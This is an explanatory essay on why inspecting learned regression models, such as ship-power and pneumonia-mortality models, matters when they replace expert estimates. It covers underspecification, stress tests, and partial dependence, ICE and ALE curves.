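# Interpretability as a condition for replacing expert judgement with learned models

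## What does it mean to inspect a model that replaces an expert's estimate?

Interpretability in machine learning is the degree to which a person can understand how a model gets from its inputs to its output. Models that learn from past data now produce estimates that experienced people used to make, such as the power a ship needs to hold a given speed, a patient's risk of death or the chance that a borrower will default. This has made interpretability a practical question in engineering, medicine and finance. Many engineers and regulators want somebody to check such a model against what the field already knows before it takes over the task.

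*Automation for Interpretable Machine Learning Through a Comparison of Loss Functions* (Parkes, Camilleri and colleagues, 2021) concludes that interpretability is essential for the safe use of machine learning, especially where automated methods replace experienced professionals. It reports experiments with neural networks, which are flexible models made of many simple connected units, trained to predict the power that a large ship's propeller shaft needs. The experiments compared ways of training the networks and did not test whether interpretable models are safer, so the claim rests on engineering judgement and needs support from elsewhere. It is also a little unclear which professionals the claim refers to. The paper is mostly about automating the tuning of a network, which specialists often do by hand, so it could mean those specialists or the marine engineers who would otherwise estimate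 the power. Replacing either group removes people who might have noticed a nonsensical result.

They objected that a person cannot see how changing an ordinary network's inputs changes its prediction, which suggests that a check should examine this relationship. If an engineer raises the ship's speed in small steps and keeps every other input fixed, the predictions trace a curve, which is the model's *learned relationship* between speed and power. The engineer also has *domain knowledge*, which is what people in a field already know about how inputs affect an outcome, from physics, experience or earlier studies. For instance, power should rise steeply with speed, and a stronger headwind should not reduce it. An *inspection* compares the model's learned relationships, or the stated reasons for its predictions, with domain knowledge.

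### Predicting a number and measuring the miss

Most of what follows concerns *regression models*, which predict a number such as power in kilowatts, a price or a risk, rather than classifiers, which sort cases into categories. Each row of the ship data held the speed through the water, the relative speed and direction of the wind, the draught (how deep the hull sits), the trim (how far the hull tilts towards bow or stern) and the measured shaft power. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until its predictions come close to the measured power.

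A flexible model can do well on its training rows by memorising them, so engineers hold some rows back. Parkes and colleagues used 70% of their rows for training, 15% for validation (checking progress during training) and 15% for testing. The *test error* is the average gap between predictions and true values on data kept out of training.

Engineers usually calculate a model's prediction error in one of two ways, and *Scientific Knowledge-Guided Machine Learning for Vessel Power Prediction* (2026) reports both. In the formulas below, e is the gap between a prediction and the true value, and n is the number of predictions. The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the gaps, ignoring their signs: (|e₁| + … + |eₙ|) / n. The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap: √((e₁² + … + eₙ²) / n). Here are two invented models and four measurements, in kilowatts.

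| | Measured power | Model A predicts | Model B predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasion 1 | 8,000 | 8,200 | 8,000 |
| Occasion 2 | 10,000 | 9,800 | 10,000 |
| Occasion 3 | 12,000 | 12,200 | 12,000 |
| Occasion 4 | 15,000 | 14,800 | 14,200 |
| MAE | | 200 | 200 |
| RMSE | | 200 | 400 |

Model B is exactly right three times and wrong by 800 kW once. Squaring makes that one large miss count for more than several small ones, so the models tie on one measure and differ by a factor of two on the other. The choice of measure also affects what a model learns. *Towards Error Measures which Influence a Learners Inductive Bias* (Parkes, Sobey and Hudson, 2021) explains that a model trained to minimise squared error should approach the mean outcome for given inputs, while one trained to minimise absolute error should approach the median, though only under fairly strict assumptions about the data. Someone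 choosing an engine for heavy weather would probably prefer model A, but these error figures alone don't show whether either model has the effect of speed right.

### How much of the task the model takes over

*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, defines automation as a device or system that performs on its own a function a human used to carry out. This definition allows quite different arrangements. The model may only advise, so the engineer makes the estimate and treats the model's figure as a second opinion. It may decide subject to an expert's approval, so its figure goes into the voyage plan once an engineer has signed it off. Or it may act alone, so its figure sets the fuel order before anybody has looked at it.

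EASA, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, defined similar levels in the 2024 issue of its concept paper on machine learning. At Level 1, the system supports a human who makes every decision and carries out every action. At Level 2, the system may select and carry out actions, while the human oversees it, can override it at any time and stays accountable. At Level 3, the system has full authority, either under remote monitoring or with no end user involved. EASA (2026) extended its draft guidance to Level 3 in June. Level 2 differs from the ship example because a power to override is weaker than a duty to approve. A Level 2 action can go ahead if the human does nothing, but a voyage plan that needs a signature can't be used until someone signs it.

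The arrangement in which an expert approves the model's decision is easy to misjudge. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, observed that automation changes human activity rather than merely supplanting it, and approving an estimate is a different job from making one. An engineer who no longer works out the power has no independent estimate to compare with the model's figure. In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. The paper also says that a software tool may not need formal qualification if people fully and independently verify its outputs, but does need it if they rely on an unverified output in safety-related work.

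Inspection probably comes up when a model replaces an expert because the expert's estimates no longer serve as a check. While an engineer still works out each number, the model's output can be compared with it. Once engineers stop doing so, they have to check the model itself before using it.

The number is also only part of what an expert supplies. An experienced engineer may notice that a draught reading is impossible, or know that the hull is badly fouled although nobody recorded it. Physicians do something of this kind. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, studied emergency-room decisions to admit or discharge patients with acute gastrointestinal bleeding, and found that the decisions drew on information missing from a standard risk score, even though the score was arguably more accurate than the physicians. (Simple formulas have often beaten experts in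 studies going back to 1954, as *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) recounts.)

An expert can also decline to answer. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues point out in *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) that an ordinary model always returns a prediction, even when it is likely to be wrong. Designers can let a model abstain when a case is ambiguous or looks unlike the training data, but someone must then be available, and still competent, to judge the cases it rejects.

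Inspection also matters for accountability. The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Policy Statement 573* (2024) maintains that AI cannot be held accountable and cannot replace a licensed engineer's professional judgement. Engineers Europe's *Advice Note to the Engineering Community in an era of AI* (2026) treats the authority to sign off work as personal, so an engineer cannot delegate it to a tool, and advises engineers to approve only work they sufficiently understand and can justify. That standard is demanding for someone who signs off a figure from a neural network, and inspecting the model is one way to gain the understanding it requires.

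### Reading the model, or reading an account of it

Some models are *interpretable by design*, meaning that they are simple enough for a person to read directly. *Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) describes them as glass boxes, with explicit decision logic and no more complexity than a human can handle. A formula with five coefficients or a small decision tree qualifies, but a formula with five hundred coefficients is too complex to read, even though every coefficient is visible.

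Some newer designs can be only partly inspected. *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Vessel Shaft Power and Fuel Consumption Prediction* (2026) describes a network that produces a separate curve for each input, and the curve for speed was roughly cubic, as naval architects would expect. However, each curve shows only what happens to an input before the network combines it with the others, so the curves do not fully explain the model.

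When a model is too large to read, engineers turn to a *post hoc explanation*, an account of the model's behaviour that a separate method computes after training. One common kind, an *attribution*, assigns each input, such as speed or headwind, a share of the prediction. Moshkovitz and colleagues prefer interpretable models where feasible, but note that many modern models have no known version that is interpretable by design, so post hoc methods are often the only tools available.

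An explanation can be sensible and well written but still misdescribe the model. Its *faithfulness* is the degree to which it describes what the model actually computes. Some financial institutions are experimenting with large language models that turn attributions into sentences for staff. Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2026) warn in *Trade-offs in Financial AI* that such sentences may be plausible but unfaithful to the underlying model's logic. If an explanation attributes an estimate to the headwind when the model relied on the month of the year, an engineer who approves the model based on that explanation has misunderstood how it works.

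Testing for faithfulness is harder than defining it. According to Moshkovitz and colleagues, the available tests measure different things, and a method may pass one and fail another. They also hold that faithfulness is rarely sufficient, since a correct explanation can still be too coarse to be useful.

### Three purposes that people confuse

A bank might use a model to predict the risk that a borrower defaults. Before the bank adopts it, a risk team wants to know whether predicted risk falls as income rises, whether this holds across the whole range of applicants, and where the model's predictions become unreliable. Once the model is in use, a loan officer reviewing an application wants to know whether to trust the score for that applicant. An applicant whom the bank has refused wants a reason, preferably one that points to something the applicant can change. All of these people might say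 they want the model to be interpretable.

Different people need different explanations of a model. A consultant whom Evite and colleagues interviewed said that the explanation at the last step of a decision can be as simple as "no, because your balance is too low", but must become more technical as one traces the decision back towards developers and auditors. The short answer may be true and just what the applicant needs, but it is nearly useless to the risk team because it reveals almost nothing about how the model will treat the next ten thousand applicants. EASA makes a similar distinction in aviation. Developers, certifiers and accident investigators want detail about how inputs relate to outputs and where performance is poor, while flight crews and air traffic controllers want help anticipating and understanding what the system does, in time to use that information.

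An explanation's success at one purpose is therefore weak evidence that it will succeed at another. An explanation that helps a pilot may be useless for certification, and a thorough set of curves that lets reviewers spot a bad model in the office would only distract the pilot. The main concern here is the check before approval, because that is when an organisation decides whether a model may take over an expert's task.

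### What practitioners say they need

*Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (Hong, Hullman and Bertini, 2020) reports interviews with 22 practitioners from 20 companies in banking, healthcare, manufacturing, transport and other fields. The study predates the widespread use of large language models in offices, but it is a good record of why professional model builders wanted to understand their models. Their reasons fell into three groups: validating and improving a model; supporting decisions and learning about the world; and gaining confidence in a model and winning other people's trust.

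Many interviewees said that they could not rely on aggregate statistics alone to validate a model. A physician who worked with a mortality model said that debugging it meant both seeking high accuracy and preventing "catastrophic misclassification", such as failing to treat a critical patient in intensive care. The researchers called the people who find such problems "model breakers". They include domain experts, who may know little about machine learning but can tell when something is wrong with a model. One team turned its users' expectations into constraints on the model, for example that a prediction cannot fall as a certain input rises.

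Other needs arose once the models were in use. A scientist whose model detected abnormal oil pump operation said that stopping a pump costs money and that a manager will ask why it stopped. The head of AI at a bank said that staff have to be able to justify a refusal to a loan applicant.

A few interviewees implied that including interpretability at all signalled diligence, and that this reassured colleagues or users whether or not it explained any given decision. An inspection that would never have found a problem can reassure people in the same way. Most of the 22 interviewees built models or the tools around them, so the study's evidence about domain experts is largely second-hand.

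Evite and colleagues interviewed 20 finance professionals in 2025, most of them in Europe. The interviewees treated accuracy and regulatory compliance as prerequisites, and ease of understanding as what decides whether people adopt a tool. One of them had shown attribution charts to a business team used to regression coefficients. The team could not follow the charts, so the presenter had to translate them by hand into descriptions of how each input behaved.

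Moshkovitz and colleagues surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Respondents could name more than one goal. Twenty named understanding patterns in data, twenty named trust and eighteen named debugging. Only three mentioned compliance with regulations, whereas a very large proportion of the 2020 interviewees had mentioned it. The most likely reason is that banking and healthcare were heavily represented in the earlier sample, while the later one included researchers.

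The survey also asked how respondents checked whether their explanations were correct. Eight of the 34 either had not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it. Fifteen compared the explanations with expert knowledge. But if an explanation counts as correct because it agrees with the experts, that agreement cannot also be evidence that the model matches expert knowledge. A method that always returned the explanation the experts expected would score perfectly on this test, whatever the model had learned.

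## Why is a low error on test data not enough?

A low test error shows that a model predicts well on new cases that resemble its training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, treat this as a contract with limited terms, since it covers only average performance on future data from the same source. The argument for also inspecting the model runs as follows:

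1. Engineers usually pick test rows at random from the same records as the training rows, so any accident in how those records came about affects both.
2. Many different functions fit the records about equally well, so the test error gives little reason to prefer one of them.
3. Those functions can give very different predictions where the records are sparse, or after conditions change.
4. The expert who would have noticed a strange prediction no longer makes the estimate.

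Suppose a ship's captain slows down in strong headwinds. The ship's records, including the rows used for testing, then contain almost no cases of high speed in a strong headwind. If one test row in a thousand is such a case and the model's power prediction for it is wrong by 5,000 kW, the mistake adds about 5 kW to the mean absolute error. Only an engineer who still worked out the power for such a voyage would see that the prediction was absurd.

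### The pneumonia models

In *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality*, Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues (1997) tried to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home. They used the records of 14,199 adult inpatients at 78 hospitals, about 11% of whom died. Clinical experts chose 46 variables, including age, blood pressure and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers trained models on 9,847 patients and tested them on the other 4,352.

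The researchers compared eight models, including a neural network, a system that learned if-then rules, a method that looked up the most similar past patients, and logistic regression, a standard statistical formula that gives each input a weight. For each model, they measured what share of the patients predicted to survive had actually died. Among the roughly 30% of patients a model rated safest, fewer than 1.5% had died. The eight error rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether the models selected 10% of patients or 60%. The researchers calculated that reliably distinguishing logistic regression from any one of the others would have taken between 27,000 and 2.6 million test patients. Based on these figures, a hospital could reasonably have chosen whichever model was easiest to install.

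Rich Caruana, who worked on that study, later explained why the project did not use its neural networks on patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that the networks were the most accurate models, as measured by AUC. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect). On one of the project's datasets, the neural network reached 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. On the 14,199 patients, the network's lead was only about 0.02.

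The rule-learning system, however, had produced a rule that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma had a lower risk of dying. Hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. The rule correctly described what happened in those hospitals, but it was dangerous as a guide to whom to send home, because an asthmatic patient at home gets no intensive care.

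Test data from the same hospitals could not reveal this fault. Doctors had treated the asthmatic patients in the test set just as aggressively, so a model that had learned the rule would have predicted their survival better than a model that hadn't. Cooper and colleagues had explicitly stated the assumption that fails here, that a patient with a very low probability of death in hospital would also have a very low probability of death at home.

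The team inferred that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They could have repaired this, for example by retraining the networks without the asthma variable, but they worried that nobody could tell what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women had also received aggressive treatment, for instance, a network might recommend sending them home as well. The project therefore went ahead with logistic regression, which had also learned that asthma lowered risk, but whose asthma weight anyone could find and change. People caught this fault before it reached a patient, so the case provides little evidence about how common such faults are.

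### How an additive model exposed the fault

Twenty years later Caruana and colleagues returned to the same patients with a *generalized additive model*, which learns a separate curve for each input and adds up the results. For a risk of death p, it has the form

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f₄₆(x₄₆)

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying. On the right, β₀ is a baseline score, each x is an input such as age, and each f is the curve that turns that input into points of risk. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line. Because the model only adds these scores together, a reader can see the whole model by looking at all the curves. A second version also included ten terms for pairs of inputs, such as age and cancer, which the researchers displayed as heat maps.

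| Model | AUC on the 4,352 test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (each tree corrects earlier ones) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

The differences are small, but on these data at least, readability cost no accuracy.

The model predicts a probability, so it is a regression model, even though the records show only whether each patient lived or died. Nobody can measure a patient's true risk, so the error in a single patient's prediction can't be calculated the way an engineer can calculate it for shaft power. AUC avoids this problem because it measures only how well the model ranks patients by risk.

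The asthma term was easy to find because it had its own graph, which showed a lower score for patients with asthma. Suppose a patient's baseline score is −2.2, which corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If asthma contributes −0.3 (an invented figure), the total is −2.5 and the predicted risk falls to 7.6%. Caruana and colleagues say an editor can either delete the term or use medical knowledge to redraw it so that asthma raises the score. If the redrawn term contributes +0.3, the same patient's predicted risk becomes 13%. Each term averages zero over the training patients, so an editor can delete one without biasing the model's predictions overall.

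Medical experts have to set the size of the redrawn effect, since the records contain no asthmatic patients whom doctors treated at home. The correction would also probably make the model slightly worse on the test set, where asthmatic patients did survive more often, so a team that accepted only changes that improved the test score would have rejected it.

The graphs also showed other questionable patterns that the AUC had not revealed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, perhaps because those patients received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape, and 91% of patients turned out to have a recorded heart rate of zero. The database used zero for normal or missing values, so it contained no heart rates between 40 and 120.

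But a readable curve doesn't settle such questions. The predicted risk jumps around age 67 and again at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not say whether either jump was real. They also warn that the curves describe correlations, so adding or removing one input can change the curves of the others.

### Equal scores, different models

Any model that fitted the pneumonia records well enough would tend to learn that asthma lowers risk. D'Amour and colleagues call this kind of fault structural, because a model fits the data better by learning it. They mainly study a different problem, *underspecification*, in which a training process could produce many models with equally good test results. An arbitrary choice, often of the random seed (a number that fixes the random starting point of training), then determines which model the engineers get.

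Their simplest example is a textbook model of an epidemic. In a population of N people, S are still susceptible and I are infected. The disease spreads at rate β and people stay infectious for D days on average, so the number infected changes by βIS/N − I/D per day. Early on, almost everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and infections grow at a rate of about β − 1/D. Early case counts can be used to estimate only that difference, not β and D separately. For instance, β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2 both give 0.2, so they fit the early data equally well. But infections peak at about 30% of the population with the first pair and about 4.5% with the second. In the researchers' own simulation, fits to the same early data predicted peaks that were orders of magnitude apart.

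The same thing happened in an experiment with real data, which predicted eye pressure from people's genes. Neighbouring genetic variants tend to occur together, so analysts usually keep only one from each cluster, and which one they keep hardly affects accuracy. The researchers built 1,000 models using different choices of variants. All did about equally well on British test participants, but their errors varied far more on participants from other backgrounds. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was only 0.135, where 1 would mean that the models came in the same order both times, so choosing the best model on the British test set would have been almost no help in finding a good one for everybody else.

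Another experiment used 15 neural networks that predicted the risk of acute kidney injury from hospital records, again with similar test scores. Staff tend to order extra blood tests, at unusual hours, for patients who need close monitoring. A network can learn from these habits as well as from the patient's condition, and the habits may differ in another hospital. The researchers ran a *stress test*, which probes a model with inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness. They shifted the recorded times of day and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, which made the networks less accurate by different amounts. Two networks that differed only in their random seed both changed many of their decisions, but mostly for different patients or at different times from each other. In a preliminary trial, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on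 the ordinary test, so relying on it was apparently unnecessary.

More recent work has found the same problem in other fields. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks to forecast how much large American companies' share prices would fluctuate the next day. They combined four network designs with three optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's internal numbers during training. In 59 of 66 comparisons between the twelve set-ups, they could not detect a difference in average error. When they trained networks from identical starting points and changed only the optimiser, the networks' predictions differed by 5–17% of the typical forecast error, but the sizes of their errors differed by less than 0.7% of it.

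Such a modest disagreement wouldn't matter for many purposes, but it did when the researchers used the forecasts to rank shares and build portfolios, because the amount of trading varied by up to 58% between portfolios with comparable risk-adjusted returns. Two networks of the same design could also learn quite different responses to a large recent shock, which a reviewer could see on a graph but not in the error figures.

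In *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models*, Lockfisch, Schwethelm and colleagues (2025) trained 1,500 networks to classify medical images. In the main experiment, they made 50 copies of each network, identical except for the random starting values of the last layer. All but two of the 1,000 copies were statistically indistinguishable in accuracy from the best of their group. Yet the share of images on which copies disagreed ranged from 1.2% for blood cells to 50% for breast ultrasound. An image counted even if only one of the 50 copies disagreed, so the 50% figure sounds worse than it is. Still, some patients' diagnoses depended on the random starting values. Larger networks disagreed less when they were also more accurate, so better accuracy does help.

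### Foundation models for tables

The newest models for tabular data might seem to avoid this problem, because their users don't train them. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) describes TabPFN, a neural network that its developers trained on a large collection of synthetic datasets generated by randomly constructed models of cause and effect. A user supplies labelled rows along with the new cases, and the network predicts the labels of the new cases without further training. It has outperformed the leading alternatives on many different tasks.

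Training a model on cause and effect could plausibly make it rely less on accidental patterns. Liu, Khalil and Goel (2026), in *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens*, tested this by adding an artificial column to four datasets. They made the column rise with the outcome in the training rows and reversed that link in the test rows. On a heart-disease dataset, TabPFN, a model trained this way, still got 87% of cases right, against 49% for logistic regression. On an income dataset it did about as well as the simpler models. On a dataset of law students, where it normally does well, it fell to 21%, worse than tossing a coin and well below the 56% of a random forest. Liu and colleagues attribute this drop to how unbalanced that dataset is. TabPFN has some resistance to misleading patterns, but a user could not have predicted from its ordinary accuracy where that resistance would fail.

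Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model meets in use and its training data, also affects tabular foundation models. Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, compared nine of them and found that they generally did worse after a shift, with AUC falling by up to 0.06. On a dataset about home-equity loans, the models had similar AUCs on ordinary test data, from 0.70 to 0.74, but differed more on the shifted data, where two models with middling ordinary scores did best. However, the ordinary test set had only 278 rows, which makes its scores noisy and weakens the evidence that the ranking changed. Across all three datasets, models with better ordinary scores also tended to do better after the shift. A test score is therefore useful but incomplete evidence of how a model will perform on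 other data.

The order of the columns in a table may also affect a model's prediction, even though a ship needs the same power whether headwind is listed before or after draught. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) recommends building future models so that column order cannot affect a prediction, which released models do not guarantee.

### Could better tests find the faults instead?

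Caruana (2017) asked in a lecture whether a hospital could safely use a model that had learned from a million patients and reached an AUC of 0.95. He answered no, because a human expert must be able to understand and edit the model first. The pneumonia case does not fully support this claim, because reading the model revealed a fault that another method might have revealed too. D'Amour's team and Liu's team both found faults by changing the data and watching the predictions, without reading the models. So an organisation might do better to spend its effort on harder tests.

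Stress tests work well when people can name the worrying condition in advance and safely collect data from it. A clinic that buys a new camera can photograph some patients with it and check the model's diagnoses. A shipowner can run a ship at unusual speeds and draughts and measure the power. Such tests may also become easier to run, since *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) works out the smallest stress test that can decide between two models that fit the same data. D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, but add that designing good ones takes domain knowledge and that a model's result on one is often a poor predictor of its result on another.

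Lockfisch and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't require a list of worrying conditions: a hospital can run many equally accurate models together and send a case to a doctor whenever they disagree. This should catch many of the arbitrary predictions that underspecification produces, but it can't catch a mistake that all the models share. In their study, all the models got some of the same images wrong. Models trained on the pneumonia records would probably all have predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma.

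A doctor could have found the asthma fault in the neural network by entering the same patient twice, once with asthma and once without, and comparing the two risks. This is both a stress test and an inspection, since it compares a learned relationship with domain knowledge, so testers and inspectors disagree less than it first appears. Much of their disagreement is about whether anyone would have thought to check asthma. The additive model displayed a graph for every term, so its reviewers found the chest-pain and heart-rate problems without having suspected them. This advantage shrinks as models grow. Caruana and colleagues also built an additive model with more than 4,000 terms to predict which patients would return to hospital, and they examined its predictions for three patients instead of the full model.

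Some faults would show up only in data that nobody can safely collect. Finding out how asthmatic patients with pneumonia fare at home, for example, requires leaving some of them at home. Cooper and colleagues observed that randomly assigning patients to home or hospital would produce the ideal data but would be unethical, because some severely ill patients would miss the hospital care they needed. They proposed giving the model to randomly selected clinicians and comparing how their patients fared with how other clinicians' patients did. This trial is much better because clinicians can ignore bad advice. But it protects patients only while clinicians still make the decision, and an overall death rate could hide harm to a small group such as asthmatics. The team also planned to study records of patients whom doctors had already chosen to treat at home. Those patients were presumably healthier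 to begin with, so their records would also contain misleading patterns.

Engineers can't measure a model's error in advance for conditions that are too rare or dangerous to create on purpose, such as a ship holding full speed in a severe storm. But they can check whether the power it predicts the ship will need rises as the headwind strengthens.

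## How can a learned relationship be compared with known behaviour?

The simplest way to trace a learned relationship is to vary one input while holding the others fixed. Parkes and colleagues did this with speed for their ship-power networks. They set every other input to its most common recorded value, varied speed from its lowest to its highest recorded value over 150 evenly spaced points, and ran these invented rows through each trained network. If f is the model, x the input under study and c the fixed values of the other inputs, the curve is f(x, c) plotted against x.

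The domain knowledge used to check a learned relationship may be more or less exact. In calm water, power rises roughly with the cube of speed, so going from 12 to 15 knots should multiply it by about (15/12)³, or 1.95. A learned curve that rises by only a fifth over that range has the right direction but badly underestimates the effect. For headwind, an engineer may know little more than that power shouldn't fall as the wind strengthens.

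Such a curve describes the model at only one setting of the other inputs. Suppose a network has learned that tilting the hull towards the bow reduces the power needed when the ship is heavily loaded but increases it when the ship is empty. An engineer who draws the trim curve for a loaded ship will see only the reduction. Drawing more curves helps, but covering every combination of four other inputs at five settings each would take 625 curves.

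### Averages that hide opposite effects

Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced *partial dependence*, which replaces the single setting with an average over the records. To find the value at 12 knots, the engineer changes the speed in every row to 12 knots, leaves each row's other inputs as they were, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this at other speeds gives the curve

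PD(x) = (1/N) · Σᵢ f(x, cᵢ)

where N is the number of rows and cᵢ stands for the other inputs in row i.

A partial dependence curve averages a model's predictions over the observed values of the other inputs, so it doesn't depend on one arbitrary setting of them, but opposite effects can cancel out in the average. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) simulated 1,000 rows in which raising one input by a unit increased the outcome by 5 in about half the rows and reduced it by 5 in the rest, depending on the sign of another input. They trained boosted trees on these rows, and the partial dependence curve came out almost flat, as if the input didn't matter.

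An *individual conditional expectation* (ICE) plot shows a separate curve, f(x, cᵢ), for every row instead of averaging them. For the simulated data, the ICE curves split into a rising group and a falling group. If all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height, the input has the same effect whatever the other inputs are, and the average is a fair summary.

An average curve also hid differences between patients in a clinical trial of 156 people with depression, who had received either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The average curve suggested that the choice of treatment made no difference to the model's predictions. The individual curves showed that switching treatments changed a patient's predicted depression score by between −3 and +3 points, a range that matters clinically. The model generally predicted better results from therapy for married patients and from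 the drug for unmarried ones, a pattern that a psychiatrist could question once it was visible.

Some of the variation between individual curves may come from noise in the training data. To test for this, Goldstein and colleagues generated 19 data sets in which the input had the same effect in every case, trained a model on each, and hid the real plot among the 19 resulting plots. A viewer who guessed at random would have a 1 in 20 chance of picking the real one. The depression plot stood out. A plot of how acidity affected predicted wine quality was much harder to pick out, so the evidence for that pattern was modest.

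The wine model also shows why it helps to mark on each curve the value that the row actually had. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted quality fell as pH rose and then began to climb. No such wines in the data had a pH in the range where it climbed, so that part of the curve was the network's guess. When a ship model's curve bends strangely at 19 knots, the engineer should first find out whether the ship has ever sailed at 19 knots in those conditions. (Curves in such empty regions are also easier to manipulate deliberately.)

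### Inputs that move together

Partial dependence has a further problem when inputs are correlated. If a ship usually sails slowly when heavily loaded, setting every row to 17 knots creates many voyages at high speed and deep draught that the ship never made. A flexible model may make erratic predictions for these voyages, which count as much in the average as its predictions for realistic voyages.

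Apley and Zhu (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, tested partial dependence curves on simulated data whose true effects were known. The data had two inputs that were nearly equal in every row, and the outcome was the first input plus the square of the second, with some noise. They trained a neural network on 200 rows and repeated this 50 times with fresh data. The networks explained about 97% of the variation in held-out outcomes, close to the most that the noise allowed, but many of their partial dependence curves were too inaccurate to show the true effects.

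An engineer could avoid the invented voyages by averaging the predictions only for rows whose actual speed was close to 12 knots, then doing the same at other speeds. The resulting curve is a *marginal plot*. However, the slow rows are also the deeply loaded ones, so the curve mixes the effect of speed with the effect of draught.

*Accumulated local effects* (ALE), which Apley and Zhu proposed, avoid both problems by averaging small changes in the prediction:

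1. Divide the recorded speeds into narrow intervals with boundaries z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on.
2. For each row in an interval, calculate the model's prediction at the interval's upper and lower boundaries, keeping that row's own draught, trim and wind.
3. Subtract the lower prediction from the upper one and average these differences over the rows in the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest speed to the speed of interest, then shift the whole curve so that its mean is zero.

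As a formula, with nₖ rows in interval k and k(x) the interval that contains x, this is

ALE(x) = Σₖ₌₁…ₖ₍ₓ₎ (1/nₖ) · Σᵢ in interval k [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] − constant

Each difference compares the same voyage at two slightly different speeds, with the draught unchanged. The calculation also stays close to conditions that the ship has met. In the test with two nearly equal inputs, the ALE curves stayed close to the true effects in all 50 repetitions.

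Apley and Zhu trained a network on 17,393 hours of bicycle rentals in Washington, DC. In the partial dependence plot, predicted rentals kept rising with the "feels-like" temperature, even above 40 °C. The accumulated local effects (ALE) curve for the same network peaked at about 26 °C and then fell. The ALE curve is preferable because it relies on combinations of weather and season that occurred, while partial dependence also averages over January hours that feel like 40 °C. Apley and Zhu point out that the ALE curve also agrees better with common sense, but that isn't a good reason to choose it, because an inspector who always picks the more sensible-looking curve will pass bad models.

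An inspector sometimes needs to know how the model behaves on those unrealistic combinations. If the owner plans to run a heavily loaded ship faster than before, the model's behaviour at high speed and deep draught matters, and a partial dependence or ICE curve may reveal a fault there that ALE misses. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) recommends partial dependence and ICE when inputs are independent and ALE when they are correlated. This works well for describing a model under familiar conditions, but an inspection before a change of use probably needs both kinds of plot. When a model simply adds up a separate curve for each input, partial dependence and ALE give the same shape, so a clear difference between them shows that the effect of one input depends on another.

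The slow end of an ALE curve may come from loaded voyages and the fast end from empty ones, so the curve doesn't show what would happen if one loaded ship accelerated through the whole range. It's easy to read the curve that way, and Apley and Zhu explicitly warn against it.

### A score for when nobody knows the right shape

All these curves still need something to be compared with. Parkes and colleagues wanted a check for problems in which nobody knows the true relationship well, so they took their standard of comparison from the data. Their *Mean Fit to Median* error works as follows. For each input, they divide its recorded range into n equal intervals and find the median outcome among the rows in each interval. They then calculate the model's prediction at the midpoint of each interval, with every other input held at its own median. The score is the average distance between the two:

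Mean Fit to Median = (1/m) · Σⱼ (1/n) · Σᵢ |med(Yᵢʲ) − pᵢʲ|

Here m is the number of inputs, Yᵢʲ is the set of outcomes in interval i of input j, and pᵢʲ is the model's prediction for that interval. Every interval counts equally, however few rows it contains, whereas the ordinary test error depends mostly on the most common conditions.

Parkes and colleagues chose the median because curved relationships distort the mean. Suppose the true power is exactly the cube of the speed, in some unit, and one interval contains voyages at 8, 10 and 12 knots. Their powers are 512, 1,000 and 1,728. The median is 1,000, the true power at 10 knots, but the mean is 1,080, because the power at 12 knots is further above 1,000 than the power at 8 knots is below it. Jensen's inequality is the general result that, for a curve that bends upwards, the average output is at least as large as the output at the average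 input. The median can also deviate from the true curve, but Parkes and colleagues argue that it usually deviates less when the outcomes are skewed in this way.

To test the measure, they created 36 artificial data sets with known true relationships. Each had six inputs and a million rows. The outcome was a weighted sum of six curves, one for each input, with noise at one of four levels. The curves ranged from straight lines to fifth-degree polynomials. They trained 1,500 neural networks of random sizes on each data set and measured how far each network's learned relationships were from the true ones. Then they used R² to calculate how well the two error measures tracked this distance. R² is 1 if two quantities fall exactly on a straight line when plotted against each other, and 0 if a straight line explains none of the variation.

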